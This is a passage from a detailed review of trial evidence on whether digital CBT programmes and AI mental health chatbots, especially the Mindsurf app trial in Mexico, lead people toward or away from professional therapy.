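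Costin and colleagues also looked at people with high distress, who had the most reason to seek help. Of those who received the emails about depression, 25.0% saw a doctor or mental health professional, compared with 26.7% of the others. Leaving out people already in treatment made no difference. But the trial was small enough that the emails could have raised the share by as much as 13 percentage points, or lowered it by 18. Three weeks is also a short time to get an appointment.

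The athlete trial is too small to count as evidence either way. Only 59 of the 120 randomised athletes provided data, and they were spread over four groups. The pages on mental health and stigma improved knowledge. Kauer and colleagues' review gives an odds ratio of 57 for the pages' effect on help-seeking (1 would mean no effect), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 3,868.

### A sign of displacement in the Link trial

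Of these five trials, only the Link trial found any sign that a digital tool might keep people away from professionals. Among people who sought help in the first two weeks, 19.8% of the Link group used formal sources such as doctors, compared with 35.5% of the comparison group. More of the Link group used websites or online services (33.5% against 15.1%). The pattern continued at one and three months. The Link group also felt less upset after a month, by 2.6 points on a scale from 10 to 50, but this difference had disappeared by three months. People who worry about chatbots would predict this combination of temporary relief and less use of professionals.

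This finding is tentative. The researchers had not planned to test for it, and they call the results difficult to interpret because 15% of answers were missing at the start and about a third later. By chance, more of the Link group had searched online for mental health services before the trial (38.5% against 26.0%), so they may have preferred online help anyway. Only 29% of participants had used no health service in the previous six months, so many of the visits to doctors were probably part of existing care.

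A simple explanation for the difference between the two randomised groups is that a website full of links to online services led people to use them. Sanci and colleagues suggest that people who use online services may be at an earlier stage of illness. That might explain why a website's users differ from a clinic's patients, but the randomised groups should have been about equally ill. If the links did lead people to use those services, what a chatbot recommends could matter a good deal.

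### Do attitudes change more easily than attendance?

Users often credit online services with getting them into care. Kauer and colleagues found that an average of about 35% of young people surveyed said a service had helped them towards professional help, with results ranging from 6% to 75%. Yet none of the three randomised trials in their review found an increase in help-seeking. People can't easily tell whether they would have sought help anyway, and those who liked a service enough to answer its survey may overstate how much it helped.

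In most of the six trials reviewed by Gulliver and colleagues, information about mental health improved attitudes, by 0.12 to 0.53 standard deviations. Its effects on behaviour were practically zero (−0.01 and 0.02).

Bora and colleagues cover far more research, with 54 randomised trials and nearly 680,000 participants. The trials were published after 2016 and found in searches up to May 2023. Interventions had a statistically significant effect on attitudes in 10 of the 12 trials that measured them (83%), on intentions in 19 of 26 (73%), and on behaviour in 16 of 29 (55%). The researchers describe the difference between intentions and behaviour as pronounced.

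These counts are weaker evidence than they look. With so few trials, a difference as large as that between 73% and 55% would arise by chance about one time in six. Few people make an appointment during a trial, so detecting an increase in appointments takes a larger sample than detecting a small shift in average intention scores. Some of the 13 trials without a significant effect on behaviour may have been too small to detect one.

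On the other hand, some of the 16 successes did not involve seeing a professional. In an online support group for people with anxiety, for example, help-seeking included requesting electronic resources. In a trial with refugee men, it included talking to friends and community leaders. The success rate for attending professional care alone could well be below 55%.

Meta-analyses, which combine effect sizes instead of counting successes, give a mixed picture:

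- *Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Stigma in Young People* found that programmes against stigma improved intentions by only 0.14 standard deviations. About 56% of participants ended up above the average of the comparison group, when 50% would mean no effect. But in the two studies that measured formal help-seeking, the odds of it doubled. If 10% of young people would have sought help without such a programme, about 18% would do so with it.
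- *The effect of web-based educational interventions on mental health literacy* combined results from 2,389 young people and found no significant effect on intentions and attitudes. The estimate was 0.48 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.46. The individual studies disagreed so much that the average says little about any particular website.

Information seems to improve what people know and think about treatment without getting more of them to go. Effect sizes and trials that measured both in the same people support this finding. The broader claim that intentions change and behaviour doesn't has weaker support and isn't a general rule. Chatbots may work better than leaflets because they can answer questions and respond to a person's particular doubts.

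### People who already have symptoms

People in good mental health have no reason to see a therapist, even if they view therapy positively. In the trial by Costin and colleagues, only about 4% of people with low distress sought professional help, whether or not they received the emails about depression. Trials in the general population are therefore a poor test of whether an intervention helps people who need care get it.

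The largest meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of interventions to promote help-seeking for mental health problems* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), combined 98 studies with 69,208 participants. It found that interventions increased formal help-seeking among people who had mental health problems or were at risk of them, but not among children, adolescents or the general public. *Interventions to improve children's access to mental health care* found the same pattern in children's use of care. The pattern also appeared within a single school trial in the review by Bora and colleagues, where a three-hour anti-stigma course increased treatment-seeking among pupils who had many symptoms at the start.

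Choosing people with symptoms isn't enough to make an intervention work, though. Everyone in the trial by Han and colleagues had at least moderate symptoms, and so did many of the young people whom Costin and colleagues emailed, yet neither intervention increased help-seeking. The interventions that worked for people with symptoms often involved much more than information. Nurses trained in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that helps people work through mixed feelings about change, talked to 541 women after childbirth and raised the odds of seeking help fourfold. Primary care staff combined the same approach with practical help in getting to treatment for 266 patients with drug or alcohol problems, and the patients became more than four times as likely to start treatment. It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from choosing people with symptoms and how much from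 giving them a person to talk to.

Bora and colleagues conclude that the successful interventions removed steps between recognising a problem and getting help. In a trial with nearly 13,000 American high school students, schools screened everyone for depression and connected those who screened positive to services, and about four times as many students started using services. In India, a lay counsellor spoke to classes of adolescents, who could then see a counsellor at school or leave a request in a box outside the room. Referrals rose enormously (odds ratio 111), though a referral does not guarantee treatment. Contact with staff does not guarantee success either, since only 4 of the 10 trials in health care settings found an effect on behaviour.

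Software may also work better when a person supports its use. In one trial, veterans with symptoms of post-traumatic stress used an app called PTSD Coach with help from a clinician. Among those whose symptoms persisted, the odds of making more than two visits to a specialist were almost four times as high as in the comparison group. The trial tested the app and the clinician together, so it can't show the effect of the app alone.

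Some interventions may mainly get people into treatment sooner, rather than increase how many eventually start. One trial enrolled 841 American service members and veterans who were at risk of suicide and not in treatment. Therapists held a single phone session with each person in the intervention group about the beliefs that kept them from treatment. The odds of having started treatment were 2.5 times as high as in the comparison group after one month, but only 1.4 times as high after a year. Much of the early difference may have come from people who would have started later anyway, though a few months can matter a great deal for someone at risk of suicide.

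## What digital CBT trials show about later use of care

A website such as Link tells people where to find treatment. Digital CBT is itself a treatment, so it can affect later care in more ways. For example, some users may decide after one dull session that therapy isn't for them.

Studies of digital support usually measure symptoms but not what other care people go on to use. Kahl, Miller and colleagues (2020) expected ReachOut, an Australian website for young people, to increase professional help-seeking. In *Evaluation of ReachOut.com, an Unstructured Digital Youth Mental Health Intervention*, they followed 1,982 users for 12 weeks, but the only outcomes they measured were symptoms, suicide risk and opinions of the website.

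### Guided and unguided programmes

Digital CBT consists of a series of lessons and exercises. Users work through an unguided programme alone, while in a guided one a person also follows their progress and offers feedback and encouragement by message or phone. The lessons can be the same in both. *The Effect of Predicted Compliance With a Web-Based Intervention* describes a trial with Latin American university students in which both versions had the same seven main modules, but coaches with a psychology degree wrote to users of the guided version every week for eight weeks.

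Many people who sign up for an unguided programme barely use it. Over about six months, 2,909 people registered on MoodGYM, a free CBT website from the Australian National University, but only 1,503 of them completed even one of its questionnaires (Christensen, Griffiths and Korten, 2002, *Web-based Cognitive Behavior Therapy*).

People who have a guide complete more of a digital programme, but often don't finish it. *A pragmatic randomized waitlist-controlled effectiveness and cost-effectiveness trial of digital interventions* (Richards, Enrique and colleagues, 2020) tested SilverCloud, a guided programme, in an NHS service. Patients had completed 41% of it on average after eight weeks, and 56% after a year. *Population-based RCT of a digital cognitive-behavioural guided self-help intervention* (Newman, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2026) tested a guided app with American college students.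 The app had six to eight modules for each problem. The students received about 15 messages each from a coach, but completed only 2.4 modules on average, according to Penn State's *Digital therapy outperforms referrals to campus clinics among college students*.

The REEACT trial in English general practice gave patients weaker guidance. Technicians phoned them weekly to encourage them and solve computer problems, but offered no therapy. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports that the median patient completed two of eight sessions in the group assigned to Beating the Blues, a commercial programme, and one of six in the group assigned to MoodGYM. Sixty of the 452 patients assigned to either programme finished it.

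Stopping early doesn't always mean a programme has failed. In the SilverCloud trial, 46% of patients had recovered after eight weeks, compared with 17% of people on a waiting list. Recovery meant no longer scoring above the clinical thresholds for depression or anxiety. Yet the average patient had done less than half of the programme. Some of the researchers worked for SilverCloud, and, as the researchers point out, trials against a waiting list tend to produce larger effects than trials against usual care.

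### Three trials that recorded other care

The earliest of the three trials took place in Canberra. Christensen, Leach and colleagues (2006, *The effect of web based depression interventions on self reported help seeking*) posted a questionnaire to 27,000 people and enrolled 525 who had raised distress scores and were not in psychiatric or psychological care. One group used MoodGYM for five weeks, and another used BluePages, a website that describes treatments for depression and recommends those with good evidence. A control group only talked to an interviewer about topics such as work habits and nutrition. Everyone received a weekly phone call of about ten minutes. At the end of the programme and six months later, the researchers asked people what they had used in the past two months to cope with depression. Gulliver and colleagues disclose in their review that two of the researchers had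 helped develop both websites.

In REEACT, Gilbody and colleagues randomised 691 patients with a PHQ-9 score of at least 10 to Beating the Blues, MoodGYM or usual care from their GP. None of the patients were in specialist psychological therapy at the start, and all could use any other treatment. The researchers used GP records to count the treatment patients received over 12 months, which avoids relying on patients' memory but can miss private therapy.

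Richards and colleagues randomised 361 people who had been referred, or had referred themselves, to an NHS talking therapy service. They excluded anyone already receiving psychological treatment. People on the waiting list started treatment after eight weeks, so the trial had no control group from then on.

The table shows how many people in the first two trials used each kind of care. The Canberra figures are from the six-month follow-up. IAPT (Improving Access to Psychological Therapies) is the former name of NHS Talking Therapies.

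| Care used | Canberra: MoodGYM | Canberra: BluePages | Canberra: control | REEACT: Beating the Blues | REEACT: MoodGYM | REEACT: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 29.4% | 26.3% | 21.5% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Medication for depression | 28.4% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 82% | 77% | 84% |
| Counsellor or psychologist | 17.6% | 11.4% | 16.9% | – | – | – |
| IAPT | – | – | – | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Counsellor | – | – | – | 5% | 3% | 2% |
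| Psychology service | – | – | – | 4% | 1% | 4% |

### GP visits and medication

Digital CBT made little difference to how often people saw their GP. In REEACT, patients averaged 7.7 visits over the year with Beating the Blues, 7.0 with MoodGYM and 6.9 with usual care. MoodGYM is unlikely to have changed the average by more than about one visit a year in either direction. In the Canberra trial, the share of people who had turned to a GP was eight percentage points higher in the MoodGYM group than in the control group, but with little more than 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

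Medication use also did not clearly change in either trial. The largest difference was in REEACT, where 77% of the MoodGYM group took medication for depression, compared with 84% in usual care. That difference could also be due to chance. Many patients would like a psychological treatment instead of drugs, but few seem to have used digital CBT in this way.

These results provide little evidence about people who have never sought help. GPs recruited the REEACT patients directly or found them in their records, so everyone in the trial had already sought help, which many chatbot users have not done.

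### Therapy

In the Canberra trial, 28.9% of the MoodGYM group said at the end of the programme that they had used CBT, compared with 7.6% of the control group. Six months later, the figures were 22.5% and 6.9%. At first glance, these results suggest that digital CBT leads people to therapy.

But MoodGYM is itself a form of CBT, and people may well have counted it. At the end of the programme, only 18.2% of the MoodGYM group had seen a counsellor or psychologist, so at least one in ten had got their CBT somewhere else. In the control group, almost as many (15.9%) had seen a counsellor or psychologist, so the trial provides hardly any evidence that MoodGYM led people to therapists. Surveys of chatbot users could have the same problem if they ask about "therapy" without asking who provided it.

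BluePages is a better test of whether information leads people to treatment, because it recommends specific treatments. Christensen and colleagues predicted that it would increase the use of treatments with good evidence, but it did not. By the end of the programme, 57% of the BluePages group had sought help from family and friends, compared with 71% of the control group. Six months later, the difference had disappeared. It may have been due to chance, since the researchers tested many kinds of help, or the control group's weekly conversations about family and social life may have prompted them to talk to people. If the difference was real, it matters for later care, because friends and relatives often encourage people to see a professional.

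REEACT contains a possible sign of displacement. Over the year, 13% of patients in usual care used IAPT, compared with 5% of those with Beating the Blues and 7% of those with MoodGYM. Gilbody and colleagues describe the use of services as similar across the groups and give no statistical test for this difference. A rough calculation from the rounded percentages suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 trials. However, the researchers compared nine kinds of care, so a gap this large in at least one of them is much more likely. Patients with digital CBT used counsellors more than those in usual care, though that difference was smaller.

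If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations other than patients losing interest in therapy. Many IAPT services offered computerised CBT, and 19% of the usual-care group had used some form of it within four months. Some patients in that group may have gone to IAPT for the same kind of programme that the trial gave to the other groups. GPs may also have delayed referring patients in those other groups. The researchers wrote to tell GPs which group each patient was in, and a GP has less reason to refer someone who has just started a course of CBT.

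It is hard to say whether any such displacement did harm. After four months, about half of the patients given digital CBT still scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 44% of those in usual care, so faster recovery does not explain why the digital CBT groups used IAPT less. But after a year, the groups that used IAPT less were on average no worse off, with 35% of patients given Beating the Blues and 30% of those given MoodGYM scoring 10 or more, compared with 40% of those in usual care.

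In the SilverCloud trial, 55 of the 241 people who received the programme had further mental health treatment during the follow-up. That is 23%, although the paper gives 25.7%, which would fit a total of 214. Without a control group, these figures can't show whether more or fewer people would have had further treatment if they had started with something else.

### Newer trials and cost studies

The trial by Newman and colleagues is by far the largest discussed here. The researchers invited every student at 26 American colleges to a mental health screening and randomised 6,205 who had an anxiety disorder, depression or an eating disorder, or were at high risk of one. Half were offered the guided app and the others were referred to their campus clinic. About 74% of the first group started the app, and 30% of the second had at least one therapy session or a new prescription. The share of students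 who took up treatment was therefore about two and a half times as high with the app. Penn State describes uptake as seven times greater, which is roughly the ratio of the odds.

This result shows that students are much more willing to open an app than to visit a clinic. It doesn't show whether the app kept anyone away from the clinic, because the two percentages count different things. That would require comparing clinic visits in both groups. Recruitment also ran from October 2019 to November 2021, when the pandemic made it harder to see a therapist in person. The app group had slightly better health. The share with any of the disorders was 4.9 percentage points lower than in the referral group after six months, and 3.8 points lower after two years.

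Smaller trials have counted visits in every group, but they include too few people to detect anything but a very large effect:

- *Depression during the pandemic.* *Effects of Remotely Delivered and Web-Based Interventions on Depression Severity* reports visits to mental health clinicians over 24 weeks for 97 American patients. Those with online CBT averaged 1.7 visits, compared with 2.5 for those who received only wellness phone calls and 3.6 for those in a mindfulness programme. The differences were not statistically significant.
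- *Cancer patients with distress.* *Randomized Controlled Trial of Group‐Blended and Individual‐Unguided Online Mindfulness‐Based Cognitive Therapy* tested a relative of CBT that adds meditation. Between 36% and 41% of each group saw a psychologist, psychiatrist or other specialist service during the trial, with no significant difference between the online programmes and usual care.

Patients who recover through online CBT might then use less care. In *Healthcare use in patients with cardiovascular disease and depressive symptoms*, 70 patients received online CBT with support from nurses. Those with lower depression scores afterwards tended to cut their outpatient and primary care contacts more over the next year. The CBT may have harmlessly replaced some of this care, but the finding is only a correlation within the CBT group, and the contacts were not specifically for mental health.

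Cost studies offer an indirect test, since a programme that replaced a lot of other care would save a health service money. SilverCloud cost about £95 a person, and Richards and colleagues estimated a less than 0.5% chance that it lowered total costs over eight weeks. This rules out much displacement in the short run, but the comparison group was waiting for therapy, so there was little care to displace. A more recent Irish study, *Changes in Workplace Productivity and Estimated Cost Savings*, covers 11,131 SilverCloud patients between March 2023 and May 2024. It estimates savings from better productivity at work, which could be large even if people used as much care as before. Patients in Ireland also needed a referral from a health professional to use the programme, so unlike most chatbot users, they were already in contact with care.

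### When a programme fails or people abandon it

Someone who gets nothing out of digital CBT because the exercises feel impersonal may realise that they want to talk to a person, and book an appointment. Someone who feels no better after three weeks of exercises may instead conclude that CBT, or any other treatment, won't work for them.

Interviews with 36 REEACT patients make both reactions plausible (Knowles, Lovell and colleagues, 2015, *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care*). Some were unable or unwilling to accept psychological therapy without contact with a person, while others liked the anonymity and flexibility of the computer. Patients who reject a programme because it lacks human contact may still accept therapy with a person.

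Bad experiences with professionals don't put everyone off seeking help elsewhere. Among the ReachOut users who had seen a mental health professional, only 55% had found it helpful, and the rest were still using a mental health website. But the study included only people who had come to the website, so it missed anyone who had given up on help altogether.

It is difficult to measure how failure affects later care. People who abandon a programme differ from people who finish it, and they may be less likely to attend therapy for the same reasons, such as lack of time or severe depression. They are also more likely to drop out of studies. In the Canberra trial, a third of the MoodGYM group did not complete the questionnaire at the end of the programme, compared with 12% of the control group, and the people who dropped out had been more depressed at the start. The trial therefore has the least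 data on the people most likely to have been put off.

REEACT avoids much of this problem because so few patients finished. Comparing everyone who was given a programme with everyone who wasn't largely compares people who abandoned digital CBT with similar people to whom the researchers never offered it. The first group saw their GPs as often as the second and took about as much medication, so abandoning a programme does not seem to put people off medical care in general. The first group used IAPT less, however, so abandoning a programme might put some people off talking therapy.

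In *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavior Therapy as a Prequel to Face-To-Face Therapy*, Duffy, Enrique and colleagues (2020) followed 123 patients at an English service that offered SilverCloud, an online CBT programme, to people waiting for face-to-face therapy. Most had moderate to severe symptoms. They waited an average of 159 days and spent about 47 of those days on the programme. Afterwards, 92 (75%) attended at least one therapy session.

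Of the 113 patients who had left the service by the end of the study, 45 had dropped out of treatment. Their average PHQ-9 score at the end of the programme was nearly the same as that of the patients who stayed (12.1 and 11.5), which suggests that disappointment with the software was not the main reason they left. Many left with symptoms that still called for treatment. Of the 43 dropouts with complete scores who had been above the clinical thresholds at the start, only 11 were below them when they finished the programme.

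The dropouts had been less engaged from early on. They attended an average of 2.6 online reviews with a clinician, compared with 3.8 for the others, and their clinicians rated the relationship lower as the programme went on. Low engagement with digital CBT may be a sign that someone won't stay in therapy, whether or not it contributes to their leaving.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 75% attendance is good or bad after a five-month wait. One of the two clinicians interviewed thought the programme might save two therapy sessions per patient because it covered the basics. That would shorten each patient's therapy without keeping anyone out of it. Continuity is another problem. A clinician who later saw some of the same patients in person said it was "essentially like meeting a stranger".

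### Trials of generative AI

Unlike older digital CBT, which follows a script, generative chatbots write their own replies and let people talk for as long as they like. Three studies of these chatbots are often relevant to claims about their benefits, but none recorded what care people used afterwards.

| Study | Participants | People already in treatment | Comparison | Last follow-up | Later care |
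|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | Included (about 27%) | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Not among the outcomes |
| Ash | 305 American adults with depression or anxiety | Included (24% in psychotherapy, 36% on medication) | None | 10 weeks | Not among the outcomes |
| Limbic Care | 540 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety | Excluded if in therapy, and none were waiting for it | A workbook with the same CBT content | 6 weeks | Only the intention to see a therapist |

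What researchers can learn from a trial depends on who takes part. They need participants who are in care or waiting for it to test whether a chatbot leads people to cancel appointments or leave therapy, but they need people who are neither in care nor waiting for it to test whether a chatbot brings new people into care. In both cases, they also have to record participants' later care and compare it with a control group's, as Angelucci and colleagues did in Mexico.

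Heinz and colleagues published the Therabot trial in 2025. According to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial on the research blog The Mental Elf, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. An improvement this large could plausibly change whether people want a therapist. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and someone who started looking for a therapist after the first month might well still have been waiting when it ended. The trial did not record later care. Even if it had, some of the effect could have come from the staff, who read every reply Therabot sent and contacted participants when one was inappropriate.

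In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed people who had found the Ash app through advertisements. Average PHQ-9 scores fell from 15.5 to 10.2 over ten weeks. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because people tend to sign up when they feel at their worst. The researchers, two of whom work for the company behind Ash, excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction. This was sensible for safety, but it left out the people for whom a delay in treatment is most dangerous.

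The users who did not improve are the most interesting for later care. Hull and colleagues classed 147 of the 305 users as non-responders, whose symptoms on average stayed above the clinical threshold throughout. Of these, 110 were not in psychotherapy at the start, and the study doesn't show whether they later looked for a therapist. Only 22% of people who stopped using Ash within six weeks had improved first, so most of them also still had symptoms.

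Limbic Care, from the makers of the NHS referral chatbot Limbic Access, delivers CBT exercises and emotional support instead of referrals. Its developers gave the app to 322 people and a PDF workbook to 218. Over six weeks, people spent an average of 61 minutes with the app and 16 with the workbook, yet depression and anxiety fell by about the same amount in both groups. People can evidently spend much longer with a chatbot without improving more, so heavy use is a poor sign that someone no longer needs treatment.

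This trial came closest to measuring later care. At the start and after six weeks, participants rated how likely they were to arrange to see a therapist in the next three months. The rating rose more among the 94 people who had completed one of the app's guided sessions than among a comparable group of workbook users. But the difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and people who choose to complete a guided session may already be more open to therapy. Even a clearer result would not have shown whether anyone saw a therapist, as the trial by Han and colleagues illustrates.

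## A randomised trial of an AI app and psychotherapy use in Mexico

Angelucci and colleagues, the economists who developed the model of complements and substitutes, also ran the trial that tests it most directly. Between April and December 2025, they gave a random half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot. They surveyed both groups after one, two and six months, each time including questions about therapy. Women with the app felt better and were more likely to be seeing a therapist than women without it.

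### The women and the app

The researchers recruited women through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that asked whether they were interested in their emotional well-being and did not mention an app or treatment. About 826,000 people saw the advertisements, 31,259 clicked, and 6,690 completed a screening survey. To qualify, a woman had to live in Mexico, be between 18 and 50, have no graduate education and have a household income below about $1,435 a month. She also had to score at least 3 out of 12 on the PHQ-4, a four-question screen for depression and anxiety. The researchers classed scores of 3 to 5 as mild distress, 6 to 8 as moderate and 9 to 12 as severe.

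Participants were 38 years old on average, and about half had jobs. Mexico has one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, compared with 16 in the United States, but 31% of the women had seen a therapist in the previous year.

Mindsurf is a commercial app based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Users can keep a mood diary, assess their symptoms, follow guided exercises and talk to a chatbot, which also suggests exercises. The chatbot draws its replies from a library of clinical texts and treatment manuals, and the company limits it to mental health. When someone asked for a recipe, it declined and described the principles of healthy eating instead. If a user's messages suggest self-harm, the chatbot encourages her to contact an emergency number, a helpline or a person she named when she registered. Staff review conversations that the software flags and check samples of the rest for dangers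 it missed.

The comparison group got the app only after six months. About 95% of the women answered the first survey and 82% answered the last, and response rates did not clearly differ between the groups. Drop-out is therefore much less of a problem than in the Canberra trial of MoodGYM, where people using the programme dropped out far more often than the other participants.

### Better mental health despite falling use

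Across the three surveys, women with access to the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better than the comparison group on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Their PHQ-8 depression scores were 1.6 points lower than the comparison group's average of 11.8. Half of them had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the comparison group. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (September 2026), the researchers' later summary, reports this difference as 12.6 percentage points.

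Severe symptoms were also less common with the app. In the comparison group, 10% of women had severe depression and 16% had severe anxiety. These shares were 2.7 and 2.3 percentage points lower in the app group. But the app could have made a few women worse while it helped a larger number. The results also do not measure suicide risk, which the PHQ-8 leaves out.

The gains were larger than specialists expected. In a survey of 25 experts, the median forecast was an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations after three weeks, and the trial found about 0.30 after a month. The gain may be partly due to the comparison group having no app. In the trial of Limbic Care, the comparison group had a CBT workbook and did about as well as the app group.

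Most women soon stopped using Mindsurf. The table shows the share who opened the app in the week of each survey, along with the differences between the two groups.

| Survey | Used the app that week | Better mental health with the app (standard deviations) | Comparison group in therapy in the past month | Extra therapy attendance with the app (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | 0.31 | 15% | 3.2 |
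| 2 months | 36% | 0.32 | 16% | 5.4 |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.25 | 15% | 7.6 |

In the first week, 82% used the app. Women with access for the full six months spent an average of 242 minutes on it in total. Thirty-seven percent of sessions started between 9 pm and 6 am, when few therapists work.

After three months, the researchers randomised the women with the app again to test whether longer access helped. Half kept full access, while the other half kept only the mood diary. The extension raised total use by 68 minutes, or 39%, but these women were no better off at six months. Their mental health was 0.03 standard deviations worse, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 worse to 0.10 better, so a small benefit is still possible. The result applies only to use after the third month, when about a fifth of the women were still active, so it doesn't show that the first few weeks of use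 were unnecessary.

Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early and kept them up without the app. At six months, women with access to the app did breathing exercises on 0.4 more days a week than the comparison group, and wrote about their thoughts and feelings on 0.3 more days. The researchers estimate that better sleep and healthier behaviour account for 34% to 48% of the improvement in mental health. This estimate is doubtful because people also sleep better when they are less depressed, and because the PHQ-8 question about sleep counts towards both the sleep measure and the depression score.

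Heavy users didn't gain much more than light users. The estimated benefit was only 0.01 standard deviations larger for a woman who spent 151 minutes on the app in the first month than for one who spent 20 minutes.

### More women in therapy

At each survey, the researchers asked women whether they had attended any session with a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the past 30 days. About 15% of the comparison group had done so each time. The share was higher among women with the app, by about 3 percentage points after one month, 5 after two months and 8 after six. The average difference was 5.2 points, or 35% of the comparison group's rate.

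The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 7 points. It is less certain that the effect grew over time. If the effect had stayed constant, a gap as large as the one between the first and last surveys would occur about 7% of the time.

The app seems to have increased the number of women in therapy, with little effect on how often each one went. In the month before the last survey, the women with the app averaged 0.80 therapy visits and the comparison group 0.51. Dividing these averages by the share of each group that attended gives about 3.5 and 3.4 visits for each woman in therapy.

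Women who had not seen a therapist in the previous year account for about three-quarters of the overall rise in attendance, which suggests that existing patients staying in therapy longer explain only a small part of it. The app raised attendance by 5.7 points among these women, who outnumbered those who had seen a therapist by more than two to one. Among those who had, the estimate was 4.1 points, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI support can bring people into therapy who would otherwise not have gone.

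The extra therapy explains little of the improvement in mental health, and most women with the app got better without therapy. Angelucci and colleagues estimate its share of the improvement at 5% at most. That estimate rests on strong statistical assumptions, but simple arithmetic also suggests a small share. If therapy improved the mental health of each of the five extra women per hundred who had it by 0.6 standard deviations, a high estimate for CBT, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with the observed improvement of 0.29.

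The researchers also found no effect on the use of antidepressants or anti-anxiety drugs, though they do not show these results. Assuming therapy costs $100 a month, they estimate that the extra therapy cost about $31 per woman over six months, compared with about $6 for the app.

### Why therapy use rose

Mindsurf could connect users to online therapists, who charged for sessions, but only four women contacted one this way. The others must have found therapists by themselves, so referrals through the app can't explain the rise.

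Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made symptoms more manageable, which in their model could make therapy less burdensome, more beneficial, or both. They also measured two other possible reasons, stigma and ease of access. The stigma measure covered the women's own views of mental illness and what they thought their neighbours believed. The access measure covered whether a woman knew how to find a psychologist and make an appointment, and whether she had a professional's contact details.

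The table shows how much the app changed each outcome, by level of distress at the start. Numbers in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Distress at the start | Therapy attendance (percentage points) | PHQ-8 depression score | Perceived stigma among neighbours (standard deviations, higher is better) | Ease of access (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | (+1.9) | −1.1 | +0.13 | (+0.06) |
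| Moderate | +6.5 | −2.6 | +0.19 | (+0.11) |
| Severe | +8.4 | −1.4 | (+0.07) | +0.22 |

Changes in stigma do not explain the rise in therapy attendance well. The women's own views of mental illness did not change, perhaps because few of them held negative views at the start. Their impression of their neighbours' views improved a little, but it improved least among the severely distressed women, whose therapy attendance rose most.

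Symptom relief only partly explains the rise in therapy attendance. Depression fell by similar amounts in the mild and severe groups, yet attendance rose much more in the severe group. Relief could still be the cause if a small improvement makes someone who was too unwell to phone a clinic able to do so. A mildly distressed woman may already be able to phone but see less need for therapy. The timing is also compatible with relief, because mental health improved within a month while therapy attendance kept rising, and finding a therapist takes time.

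The pattern for ease of access matches therapy use more closely, with the largest improvement in the severe group, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers also measured ease of access only at six months, by which time more women with the app than without it had been to therapy. People who have seen a psychologist already know how to find one, so better access may be a result of going to therapy instead of a reason for it.

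The chatbot may have advised women to see a therapist. To protect privacy, the researchers did not see any conversations, so they can't check how often this happened. The app's self-assessments, which women used mostly in the first ten days, may also have prompted some to seek therapy by showing them that their symptoms were worse than they thought. Either explanation would also predict a larger rise in psychotherapy use among the more distressed women, even if nobody felt better first.

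Losing the app may also have increased therapy use. Half of the women with access lost the chatbot after three months, and some may have looked for a therapist as a substitute. Comparing therapy attendance between women with three and six months of access would test this. The paper reports that the extension had no detectable effect on the outcomes of interest, but its results for the two groups do not include therapy.

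### How reliable is the therapy result?

The trial relied on what women reported and did not check clinic records. People may misremember when they last saw a therapist, but this would affect both groups. A bigger concern is that women with the app might have counted it as therapy, as some MoodGYM users probably did. This is less likely because the question asked about sessions with a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist. It is also unlikely to explain the difference in attendance, which was largest at six months, when only 10% of the women still used the app.

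Women with the app might also have exaggerated their use of therapy to please the researchers. Angelucci and colleagues tested this in two ways. They had measured beforehand how strongly each woman tended to give socially approved answers, and the app's effect on therapy use was the same for women with high and low scores. At the end of the last survey, they also told a randomly chosen fifth of the women that the study expected the app to improve well-being, then asked some of the questions again. This did not increase the number of therapy visits that women with the app reported. The second test is limited because the researchers revealed what they expected for well-being, not for therapy.

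Researchers who measure many outcomes can find a striking result by chance. The trial's public registration, *Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025), lists four symptom and well-being questionnaires as the primary outcomes and does not mention therapy. The full analysis plan is not public, but the paper lists its departures from that plan, and measuring therapy attendance is not among them. The researchers also asked forecasters whether therapy use would rise or fall. Their survey, *Digital Mental Health* (2025), closed on 28 September 2025, before the six-month results, and only 40% of the experts correctly predicted a rise.

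The comparison group's design could have exaggerated the effect. If women in that group knew they would get the app after six months, some may have postponed looking for other help. Their therapy attendance stayed almost constant throughout the trial, so there is no sign that they held off more as time went on, but they could have held off from the start.

*New results on AI mental health therapists* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, calls the results "pretty strong" for a cheap intervention and expresses hope that they hold up. No detailed criticism or replications have appeared yet.

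### Displacement and other kinds of user

The trial found a net increase in psychotherapy use, from 15% to 20%, which doesn't rule out some displacement. These figures match the earlier invented example, so the same limits apply, and the app could have displaced psychotherapy for anywhere from none to 15% of the group.

The results by severity make large-scale displacement less likely. The model predicts most substitution among people with mild distress, but their therapy attendance was slightly higher with the app (95% confidence interval: about −1 to +5 percentage points). The app is therefore unlikely to have reduced the share of these women in therapy by much more than 1 percentage point, though it could have replaced therapy for some and led others to it.

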